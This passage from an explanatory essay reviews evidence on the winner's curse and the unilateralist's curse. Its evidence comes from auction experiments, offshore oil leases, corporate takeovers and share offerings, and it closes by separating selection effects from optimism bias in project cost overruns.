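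The executives had presumably survived in their own business. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a later study of the industry, attributes their survival partly to arrangements that let contractors escape the consequences of bidding too low. The laboratory had no such arrangements. Harrison and List similarly found in 2005 that experienced traders mostly avoided the curse in their usual role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one.

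Learning carries over a little between closely related problems. Among Charness and Levin's participants who got the shorter instructions, 8 percent of bids in the 100-card task were zero when people started with it, compared with 21 percent when they had first played the easier version with two kinds of card. With longer instructions and more examples, the figures were 26 and 40 percent. The easier version and the fuller instructions both helped, but even with both, most bids were still too high.

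### Mistakes without correct predictions

These results are a problem for cursed equilibrium, because players need some experience to predict how often others will take each action, but experience tends to reduce the mistake the theory describes. Cohen and Li also point out that the curse matters most where people get little practice, since a particular company is usually for sale only once.

Their alternative, *cursed rationalizability*, keeps the mistake but drops the assumption that players predict each other correctly. It first removes every action that a cursed player would never choose, whatever they expected the others to do. It then removes the actions that no longer make sense once players expect others to avoid the first set, and repeats this step until no more actions can be removed.

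Cohen and Li give an example in which somebody else's decision to stay out carries the information. Conditions are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. The first player knows which, and takes part only if they are good. The second doesn't know, and gains 1 from entering if the first player takes part. If the first player stays out, entering costs 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. A rational second player sees that the first stays out only when conditions are bad, so entering is worth

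3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5

and the second player stays out too. A cursed player also expects the first to stay out a quarter of the time, but doesn't connect this with bad conditions. That player thinks that entering alone would cost only 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2 on average, and values entry at

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0.25

The cursed player therefore goes ahead. This is the only choice that cursed rationalizability allows, while ordinary rational play allows only staying out.

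The theory also predicts the direction of the errors in takeover games, some common-value auctions and betting games, provided that players don't completely rule out any action by others at the start. Cohen and Li acknowledge that these experiments can't show whether the theory is better than cursed equilibrium. They argue that the experiments are evidence of the mistake even if the participants had no idea how others would play.

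### Reasoning about being decisive

Voters seem to do better than bidders. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, many subjects voted against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous, roughly as theory predicts. Their problem may be easier, because a juror has only two options and needs to work out only the direction of the correction, while a bidder must also work out its size. But some of these votes may have been careless rather than reasoned.

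None of these experiments tests the unilateralist's curse directly, because bidders can protect themselves by paying less and they bear their own losses. A direct test would give five people private estimates of a single action's value and let any one of them carry it out. Each of the five would then receive the same gain or loss. If the errors followed the normal model, an action worth −1 sd would go ahead 58 percent of the time with naive participants, but 8 percent with participants who used the best threshold. A few dozen rounds would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of participant. The same test would work with language models in place of people. The experimenter could also vary the group size to see whether participants demand higher estimates when more others can act, or become bolder, as Kagel and Levin's bidders did.

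## Evidence from oil leases, takeovers and share offerings

A loss on one purchase is weak evidence of the winner's curse, because a company can bid sensibly for an oil tract that turns out to be dry. Average losses over many purchases are better evidence, if the winners could have foreseen them from what they could have known when they bid. Another sign is that bidders fail to allow for the number of rivals. Researchers can test for both in American offshore oil leases, because the government publishes every bid and later production shows roughly what each tract was worth.

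### Returns on offshore leases

Low returns first worried the oil engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell. They wrote in 1971 that the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than it would have from a local credit union, excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheaper. According to AAPG Explorer, they blamed winning bids that were too high to allow a decent profit.

Mead, Sorensen and colleagues checked this in *Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales* (1980), using 1,223 federal leases on the Gulf's Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) sold between 1954 and 1969. Companies abandoned 62 percent without producing anything, and another 15 percent produced oil or gas but lost money. Including forecasts of later production, the leases returned 11.4 percent a year before tax, while American manufacturers earned 19.8 percent over roughly the same period. Even if future prices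 were 50 percent higher than forecast, the return would rise only to 13 percent.

Louisiana sold 271 offshore leases between 1945 and 1948. They drew an average of 1.4 bids each and returned 19 percent. Their promise attracted more companies, and the first federal leases off Louisiana, in 1954 and 1955, drew 3.7 bids each and returned only 7.8 percent. The oil itself was nearly as good. Leaving out the up-front price that companies paid for their leases, the state leases returned 19.5 percent and the 1,223 federal ones 19.1 percent.

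The fall in returns could be the winner's curse, but it could also be ordinary competition, since a state that gets 1.4 bids per lease probably sells too cheaply. Whether the later buyers overpaid depends on the return they needed. The figures from Mead and colleagues give the following values at the dates of sale:

| Annual return that buyers needed | Value of the leases before payments to the government | Payments to the government | Government's share |
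|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $10.7 billion | $5.6 billion | 53% |
| 10% | $5.8 billion | $4.4 billion | 76% |
| 15% | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion | 130% |
| 20% | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 244% |

Companies satisfied with a 10 percent return made a profit, while companies that could have earned 20 percent elsewhere paid almost two and a half times what the leases were worth to them. The 1980 report treated 20 percent as normal. But *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1986), by Mead, Moesidjord and Sorensen, three of the report's investigators, cites a later after-tax study by the three that found competitive returns. The leases were certainly no bargain, but the returns alone don't establish that the buyers made a systematic mistake.

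### Tracts next to a known deposit

When a company finds oil on a tract, the government may later auction the tract next door, and the company that drilled the first tract knows much more about the second than any outsider does. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, Hendricks and Porter (1988) examined 114 of these neighbouring tracts, sold between 1959 and 1969.

If outsiders never bid against a better-informed neighbour, the neighbour would offer only the minimum price, and an outsider could make money by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, outsiders therefore bid unpredictably and break even on average.

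A made-up example shows how. Suppose the neighbour knows exactly what a tract is worth, while outsiders know only that it is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 million. The government accepts no bid below $20 million. In equilibrium the neighbour doesn't bid on tracts worth less than $20 million, and on the rest it bids half the tract's value or $20 million, whichever is greater. If the highest outside bid is $30 million, that bidder wins whenever the tract is worth less than $60 million. The outsider breaks even, because the tracts it wins are worth $30 million on average. It loses an average of $20 million on the third of them that the neighbour didn't bid on, and gains an average of $10 million on the other two thirds.

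The real auctions followed this pattern. Outsiders' average profit was close to zero. They made money on tracts where a neighbour had also bid and lost money on the 19 where no neighbour had. Neighbours won 62 percent of the tracts they bid for, and on the 35 tracts that attracted no outside bid, they made an average of $6.8 million per tract in 1972 dollars. Neighbours' bids helped predict how profitable a tract would be, while outsiders' bids added little to the prediction.

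The outsiders seem to have lowered their bids by about the right amount to allow for the curse, but they won only about 55 tracts, too few to rule out a moderate average loss. The neighbours' profits also reflect more than good information. On 74 tracts, more than one company had a neighbouring lease, but these companies rarely bid against each other. Hendricks and Porter suspect that they coordinated their bids, which was legal.

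### Tracts that nobody had drilled

In areas without any wells, companies compete on more equal terms. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied the 1,260 undrilled tracts that received bids in nine sales between 1954 and 1970. Typically, six oil companies shared the cost of one seismic survey of about fifty tracts. Each company then interpreted the data on its own, dropped at least half of the tracts and looked more closely at the rest. The interpretations varied a great deal, so the companies' errors were far from identical even though they came partly from the same data.

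To estimate the selection effect in dollars, the researchers compared the average value of all tracts that received a bid of a given size with the average value of those where that bid won. They separated the tracts by how many of the twelve largest bidders (single companies or long-standing partnerships) were active nearby. Winning lowered a tract's expected value by an average of $2.7 million in 1982 dollars when up to six were active, and by $6.1 million when seven or more were. These amounts are 107 and 75 percent of the average winning bid in each group, so ignoring the effect would have been expensive.

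Most of the large bidders allowed for the winner's curse. On tracts with more competition, they bid about a third of the average value of the tracts that such bids won. Over all the sales, the average winning bid was $6.2 million, and the average tract brought in $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. The average profit was about the same with many rivals as with few, whereas bidders who ignored the curse should have done much worse with many. Texaco was an exception. It bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before that value is lowered to account for the winner's curse.

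Hendricks and colleagues also tested whether the bids were the right size, given how rivals bid. They rejected a model in which companies ignore what winning implies. On tracts with more competition, most bids were close to the equilibrium prediction. With less competition, companies that bid high seem to have overestimated the tracts' value. In Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions, experienced bidders had this problem in large groups instead. The oil result may partly reflect differences between tracts that the companies could see but the researchers couldn't, which can distort this test.

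The tests also left out the bidders most likely to fail them, hundreds of companies that took part only occasionally. The twelve largest bidders made about 80 percent of the bids, and the researchers counted the occasional bidders' bids only as competition for the others. The study is therefore good evidence about experienced companies with their own geologists, but it provides little evidence about beginners.

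A company that turns out to be the only bidder has particular reason to worry. If seven companies have surveyed an area and only one bids on a tract, the other six probably didn't like what they saw enough to bid. Hendricks and colleagues note that, for a given number of potential bidders, fewer actual bidders is bad news for the winner. An auction with a single bidder is the closest to the unilateralist's curse, and such auctions are common. *Not Knowing the Competition* quotes a finding that 93 percent of the offshore tracts sold between 1998 and 2002 attracted only one or two bids. Because the bids are sealed, the winner learns only afterwards that it was alone, so it has to allow for that possibility when it bids.

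### Other explanations for the oil data

If each company's value for a tract depended mainly on its own costs, there would be little common value to misjudge. *Uncertainty, Experience and the “Winner's Curse” in OCS Lease Bidding* tested whether this was the case by looking at how bids varied with the number of bidders. In a sale where the tracts' values were very uncertain, individual companies bid less when there were more bidders, other things being equal. They did not do so in another sale, where companies already had bidding experience and owned closely related tracts.

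The first result looks like a correct allowance for the curse, but Hendricks and colleagues cite a proof by Pinkse and Tan that bids can also fall with more rivals when values are private but related. The second result doesn't show that bidders failed to allow for the curse. In the earlier example with four oil companies, the best bid didn't depend on the number of rivals. Attractive tracts also draw more bidders and higher bids, which can hide any reduction bidders make for the curse.

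The size of the gaps between bids is stronger evidence against private values. The second-highest bid averaged about 56 percent of the highest, a gap of roughly $3 million. Differences in exploration costs could hardly explain such a gap, since a test well cost about $1 million and seismic work cost less. All the companies could also sell their oil in the same market. If values had been private, the bids would imply average profits of about $20 million per tract, which should have attracted many more bidders.

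Newer work strengthens this conclusion. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, allow for differences between tracts that only the bidders could see. They find that common values are important in these auctions but hard to detect if those differences are ignored. The pattern of joint bids in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* is also consistent with common values.

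Managers' motives are harder to rule out as an explanation for the low returns of the 1950s and 1960s. Managers who wanted large reserves more than profits could have produced those returns without misjudging any tract. It is less clear why such managers would have reduced their bids so accurately when they had more rivals.

The oil companies also had far more practice than anyone facing a rare catastrophic risk. One consortium, which included Atlantic Richfield, made 437 bids in these sales without any of the other large bidders as a partner. Results took years to arrive, but a company could use them to lower its later bids, whereas a nation that cools the planet gets one result, possibly too late to use it.

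### Takeovers

When one company buys another, the target's share price is a public estimate of its value. A potential buyer whose own estimate is lower doesn't bid, so underestimates have no effect, much as in the unilateral case. Suppose a target is worth its market value of $1 billion to anyone who might own it, and five potential buyers make independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of $100 million. The highest estimate averages $1.116 billion, so the buyer who made it, if naive, would on average think a premium of nearly 12 percent was justified, when the right premium was zero. A careful buyer would shrink its estimate towards the market price.

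Studies of takeovers usually measure how share prices move when the companies announce a deal. In a 2001 paper, Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford examined about 3,700 American mergers from 1973 to 1998. Over three days, the targets' shares rose by 16 percent relative to the market, while the buyers' shares fell by 0.7 percent, which was not clearly different from zero. Buyers who break even have not suffered the winner's curse in its strong sense. Competition between careful buyers could also produce these results, because the sellers would receive nearly all of the gains.

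Some of the losses behind this average were enormous. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz calculated in 2005 that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around takeover announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. A few deals by very highly valued companies caused this loss, and without them the shareholders would have gained. That looks more like a few huge errors than a moderate overpayment in every deal. But investors may also have taken those announcements as a sign that the buyers' own shares were overpriced, in which case part of the fall in their share prices had nothing to do with the targets.

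Boone and Mulherin tested the role of competition more directly in 2008. Most takeovers have only one public bidder, but the seller has often approached others in private. Boone and Mulherin therefore used official company filings to count the potential buyers at each stage of about three hundred large American takeovers, mostly from the 1990s. Buyers' returns were not significantly related to the amount of competition. If buyers had ignored the curse, their returns should have been clearly worse against more rivals. But even careful buyers should earn somewhat less when they face more rivals, so the lack of a visible relationship probably reflects noise in share prices as much as good reasoning by buyers.

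Malmendier, Moretti and Peters reached a less favourable conclusion in 2018 by tracking share performance for three years after each merger. They studied contests in which at least two companies had a serious chance of winning the same target, and used the losers to estimate how the winners would have done without the purchase. The winners' and losers' shares had moved closely together for three years before the merger, but over the next three years the losers' shares outperformed the winners' by 24 percent. Announcement returns did not show this difference, which suggests that studies relying on them may have missed some of the damage.

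This is the strongest evidence that winning a takeover contest can be costly, but it comes from a fairly small number of unusual contests. The estimate is also sensitive to method. A 2012 draft of the same study put the gap at 50 percent. A winner can also do badly without having overestimated the target. It may have borrowed too much for the purchase or failed to combine the two businesses, or its managers may have wanted a larger company to run or been overconfident from the start.

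Private values matter more in takeovers than in oil leases, because a target may be worth much more to a buyer with matching products or factories than to anyone else. Resale matters less, since most buyers intend to keep the company.

A very large takeover resembles an unrepeated risk decision more than an oil lease does, because a chief executive may make only one or two. But the target's shareholders receive whatever the buyer overpays, so an investor who owns shares in both companies loses nothing from the overpayment itself, whereas nobody's gain offsets the loss when a nation wrongly cools the planet.

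### New share offerings

When a company first sells shares to the public, it often sets a fixed price and rations the shares if investors apply for too many. On average, the shares then rise on their first day of trading, but an investor who applies for every issue may still not make money. Kevin Rock's 1986 explanation is that some investors know which issues are good and apply only for those. Everyone else gets fewer shares in the good issues, where they compete with the informed investors, than in the bad ones.

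Suppose that half of all new issues are worth $13 a share and half are worth $9. An uninformed investor applies for 100 shares of every issue, and receives all 100 when the issue is bad but only a third of them when it is good. If every issue sold for $11, the average value, the investor would lose $200 on each bad issue and gain $67 on each good one. Uninformed investors would soon stop applying. The price at which they break even satisfies

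(13 − price)/3 = price − 9

which gives $10. At that price the investor loses $100 on each bad issue and gains $100 on each good one. The average issue is worth 10 percent more than its price, but the average uninformed investor earns nothing. If companies need these investors to sell all their shares, they have to offer the discount.

In this model the seller makes the correction that a careful bidder would make in an auction. Uninformed investors can't lower their bids, because the price is fixed, so the only way they can protect themselves is to stay away.

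Testing Rock's model requires data on who received the shares. Singapore allocated oversubscribed issues by ballot, so researchers could calculate an ordinary applicant's chance of success. Koh and Walter found in 1989 that 66 issues between 1973 and 1987 rose by 27 percent on average when trading began. When they weighted each issue by an applicant's chance of receiving shares, the average return fell to about 1 percent, very close to what the model predicts.

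In Britain the adjustment made less difference. Levis (1990) studied issues from 1985 to 1988 and found that it reduced the average return from 8.6 percent to about 5 percent for medium-sized applications. Applicants also had to pay in advance, so they lost the interest the money would have earned. Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh (2003) reported that in Israel the adjustment turned an average return of 12 percent into a loss of 1.2 percent.

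Private values are unlikely to explain these results, because everyone who receives shares can sell them at the same market price. But if enthusiastic buyers push the first-day price above what the company is worth, the measured returns are too high for informed and uninformed investors alike. The banks that manage the issues may also set low prices to reward favoured clients, and even then the good issues would be harder to get. The allocation data are therefore stronger evidence for the selection effect than for any explanation of why companies sell their shares so cheaply.

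Unlike someone making a one-time decision about a risk, investors can also apply for small amounts of shares in dozens of offerings, so that gains on the good ones offset losses on the bad. Companies have a reason to keep these investors in the market, and they do so by selling shares at a lower price.

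## Selection or optimism bias: telling the two apart

When a buyer overpays in a takeover, a new company fails, or a railway costs far more than the government planned, the people who went ahead turned out to be too hopeful. They may be optimists by temperament, or they may judge no worse than anyone else and have gone ahead because their errors happened to make this project look better than it was. For start-ups, Artinger and Powell (2016), in *Entrepreneurial failure*, contrast statistical explanations of the excess of new companies, based on random errors in estimating uncertain opportunities, with psychological ones, based on how entrepreneurs think.

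### Two ways to produce the same gap

Let b be the average error of everyone's estimates before anybody selects among them. If N people estimate the same value and their errors are independent and normal, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

b + sd × (average highest of N standard normal errors)

For five people, the average in brackets is 1.16. Suppose that the most optimistic of five bidders overestimates by $11.6 million on average. At least three kinds of group would produce this result (amounts in $ million):

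| | Selection only | Bias only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (b) | 0 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 10 | almost 0 | 5 |
| **Average error of the highest of five** | **11.6** | **11.6** | **11.6** |
| Average error of a bidder picked at random | 0 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Average error of the highest of twenty | 18.7 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Average error of the highest of five if the sd halves | 5.8 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

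The winners' losses look the same in all three groups, so a researcher needs evidence like that in the last three rows to tell the groups apart. Even then, a positive b may not have a psychological cause, because b includes any error the group makes on average, whether from wishful thinking, a faulty method or a lie.

### The case for optimistic people

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that planners usually take an *inside view*. They concentrate on their own project, imagine how it will unfold and overlook most of the ways it could go wrong. If they took an *outside view*, they would ignore the details and look at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman's example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and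 that none of the others had finished in under seven years. His own forecast had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

Selection among forecasts can't explain that error, since every forecast was far too low. But this is a single case, and Kahneman remembered it because it was striking.

Richard Roll's *hubris hypothesis* (1986) explains why managers might bid for other companies even if takeovers created no value. In that case, a buyer who offered more than the market price would have overestimated the target, and a rational buyer would realise this and not bid. Roll suggested that managers bid anyway because they presume that their own valuation is right and the market's is wrong. Most of them make too few takeovers to learn otherwise. The hypothesis doesn't need a positive b, although it is often cited as a theory of optimism. Random errors determine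 which managers want to bid, and hubris keeps those managers from correcting for this selection.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for signs of overconfidence in chief executives' personal finances. An executive whose wealth already depends heavily on the company should usually exercise valuable stock options early and diversify. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who held such options for too long as overconfident. In their 2008 study of large American companies, the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher under these executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals. The buyer's shares fell by 0.9 percent on average, compared with 0.12 percent for other executives.

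Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared planned and actual costs for 258 transport projects in twenty countries and found that nine in ten had cost more than planned. Average overruns were 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg reasoned that honest mistakes would split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates, and concluded that promoters were misrepresenting the costs. In his later work, he gives more weight to optimism as an explanation.

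### The case for selection

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) reply in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that honest errors average out to zero only across all proposed projects, not just those that get built. Governments tend to build the projects that look cheap, and planners are more likely to have underestimated the costs of those. K. C. Brown made a similar point about companies' investment projects in a 1974 note. Selection can even explain why about nine in ten projects overrun. If an agency always picks the cheapest-looking of four designs that would really cost the same, and the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, its projects will overrun 15 times out of 16.

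To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took the 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010 to 2021 transport plan. They treated the published costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 percent. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both averaged about 30 percent. In 21 earlier studies, average overruns ranged from zero to 50 percent.

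The simulation shows only that selection could be enough. It also assumes that estimates determine which projects go ahead, but some studies of Norwegian and Swedish road planning found little or no sign that benefit-cost ratios affected those decisions. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that money is scarce, so predicted costs nearly always have some influence, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

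Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that people who start from different priors can look overoptimistic without making any mistake in reasoning. Suppose each person can choose one of four business ideas, and their beliefs about each idea's chance of success are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Each person picks the idea they rate highest and gives it an 80 percent chance on average, while anyone else gives the same idea 50 percent on average. Each person therefore tends to think that others are overoptimistic about the ideas they chose.

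Smith and Winkler's analyst can correct for selection by shrinking estimates towards a prior, but Van den Steen's entrepreneurs see nothing to correct, because each believes their own prior is right. Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads people to credit success to their own choice, blame failure on outside causes, and overestimate how precise their estimates are.

A survey that Cooper and colleagues published in 1988 is consistent with this. As Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) report in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, a third of the entrepreneurs were completely certain that their own business would succeed, but only 11 percent were certain about a business like theirs. 85 percent gave their own business better than even odds, while 48 percent gave a similar business those odds. The gap suggests that they overrated something particular to their own company, such as their ability.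 We can't tell from it whether people in general overrate themselves or whether those who do are more likely to start companies.

### Asking people who didn't act

The simplest test is to compare the winner's estimate with everyone else's. In Bazerman and Samuelson's auctions of coins and paper clips, the students' estimates were too low on average, so b was negative, but the winners still overpaid because selection outweighed this bias.

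Outside the laboratory, people who decide against a project often leave no estimate behind. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore derive a prediction that can be tested on completed projects alone. If selection causes the overestimates, the projects with the lowest true payoffs should be the most overestimated, since only a large error could have got them approved. This is a weak test, however, because bad luck during construction would produce the same pattern by lowering a project's payoff and so making its forecast look too high.

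### Assigning the options at random

An experimenter can remove selection by deciding which option each person evaluates. Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova did this in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*. The Tuck School of Business describes one of their experiments in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. People saw the listings of six recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most and estimated its price. They significantly overestimated that price, compared with their estimates for single houses that the researchers had assigned at random.

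In other experiments, participants estimated job candidates' scores or the amount of money in jars. Their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but too high for the option that looked best in a set, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. The overestimate was larger when there were more options and when the true values were closer together, as the selection explanation predicts.

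*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports that people overestimated the options they would go on to choose even before choosing them, so talking themselves into liking their choice afterwards can't be the whole explanation. Managers made the same mistake as students. These participants had little personal stake in a house or a jar, so the experiments show that selection is enough to cause overoptimism. They don't measure how much wishful thinking adds when people judge their own company.

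### Changing the noise

*From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) describes five experiments on launching a new product. Participants' demand forecasts were unbiased when they considered a product in isolation, but too high for the product they chose to launch. To vary the amount of error, Feiler and Tong gave some participants the same information in a more complicated form. An ideal reasoner would have made the same forecast from either version, but the complicated one made participants' forecasts noisier and increased their overconfidence about the chosen product. A general tendency towards optimism wouldn't explain this, unless complexity also makes people more optimistic.

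Under some conditions, participants would have earned more by launching a product at random. Suppose five products would each sell 50,000 units, so that choosing carefully between them gains nothing, and forecasts have a standard deviation of 10,000. Someone who picks the product with the highest forecast will plan for 61,600 units on average and be left with unsold stock, while someone given a product at random will plan for an average of 50,000.

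The same test gives mixed results on Flyvbjerg's figures. Overruns were larger and more varied on rail projects than on roads, but they varied most on bridges and tunnels, where the average overrun was smaller than on rail. However, there were only 33 bridges and tunnels, and the spread of overruns among completed projects is a poor measure of the errors in all the original estimates.

Swedish records are more informative because they follow projects from an early stage. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between when a project first entered the national plan and when it was ready to start. After the final decision to build, the average overrun was only 4 percent. Governments rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so they selected projects mostly on the early estimates, which were the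 ones that proved too low.

This fits selection, but it doesn't exclude optimism that fades as plans become concrete. Projects also grew during planning, as stakeholders added to them. Costs rose by at most 20 percent for half of the projects but enormously for a few, and Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect the most likely cost instead of the average. If a tunnel has an 80 percent chance of costing 100 million and a 20 percent chance of costing 300 million, the most likely cost is 100 million but the average is 140 million. A planner who honestly reports the most likely cost will therefore underestimate costs on average, even without selection or optimism. Eliasson concludes that nobody knows whether optimism bias contributes much to the overruns.

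### Checking the same people on other tasks

If the winner's error was pure luck, the same person should show no bias on tasks for which nobody selected them. Busenitz and Barney ran this kind of test in 1997 with general questions, such as which causes of death are more common, and found that entrepreneurs were more overconfident than managers in large organisations. Malmendier and Tate's use of stock options is similar, since a chance error about one takeover wouldn't explain why an executive had earlier held options for too long.

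These results suggest that some people are persistently too confident, but not that people in general are. Suppose the errors in a group of five average zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and half of the variance comes from lasting differences between optimists and pessimists. The highest estimate is still $11.6 million too high on average, but half of that, $5.8 million, comes from the winner's temperament. Selection has picked a real optimist from an unbiased group, and that person would overestimate the next project by $5.8 million on average even if nobody else were competing for it.

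Deciding can also create overconfidence without any selection among people or projects. Boyle and colleagues gave each entrepreneur one hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive or a coating for wooden furniture. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four more pieces of information, which the researchers had balanced to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. They tended to interpret this neutral information as support for the choice they already preferred, which made them more confident. That confidence then led them to distort the next piece.

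This happened whether they were leaning towards accepting or rejecting the venture, so it pushes favourable judgments up and unfavourable ones down, which isn't optimism in the usual sense. In a group where anyone can act alone, it would therefore increase the spread of the estimates, and with it the selection term, even if b stayed at zero.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Training people to take the outside view can reduce b, but somebody will still have the highest estimate. Take a project worth −1 sd, like the cooling, and suppose that every nation's assessors overrate projects by half an sd. The chance that the project goes ahead is then:

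| Who decides | Unbiased assessors | Assessors biased by half an sd |
|---|---|---|
| One designated nation | 16% | 31% |
| Any one of five nations | 58% | 84% |
| A majority of five nations | 3% | 17% |

Bias alone raises the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points over that of a single unbiased nation, and letting any of five unbiased nations act alone raises it by 42. Together they raise it by 68 points, more than the sum of the two. Training that removed the bias would still leave a 58 percent chance of a mistake. A majority vote would help more, but it can't remove a bias that all the voters share.

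Training everyone to be pessimistic could offset the selection term, but only for a particular group size and amount of noise. Bidders who learned to underestimate by $11.6 million would be right on average when they had the highest of five estimates, but much too cautious when assessing a project alone.

Flyvbjerg recommends *uplifts*, which raise a project's estimated cost by a percentage based on how much similar projects overran. If the agency keeps selecting projects in the same way, an uplift can correct its budget whatever caused past overruns. But Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that raising every project's estimate by the same percentage leaves the projects' ranking unchanged, so the agency will build the same ones. The cause does matter for a project that didn't have to compete, such as an essential bridge repair. Its estimate needs the full uplift if past overruns came from bias,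 but none if they came from selection.

An agency disappointed by its projects may also raise the benefit-cost ratio it requires. The projects it approves will then be better on average, but Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the average overestimate will be larger, because a project now needs a more favourable estimate to pass.

A second forecast of the chosen option can correct for selection if its errors are independent of those in the first. In Feiler and Tong's experiments, a second forecast significantly reduced overconfidence even when both forecasters had the same information, because they made different errors in interpreting it. A second forecast would not correct optimism that both forecasters shared.

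Eliasson argues that the cause of an overrun matters less than whether anyone can still change the decision. He wants governments to investigate more projects than they intend to build and to cancel those whose costs rise too far. That would limit the damage from optimism, lies and selection, as long as the later estimates are better than the first and construction hasn't started.
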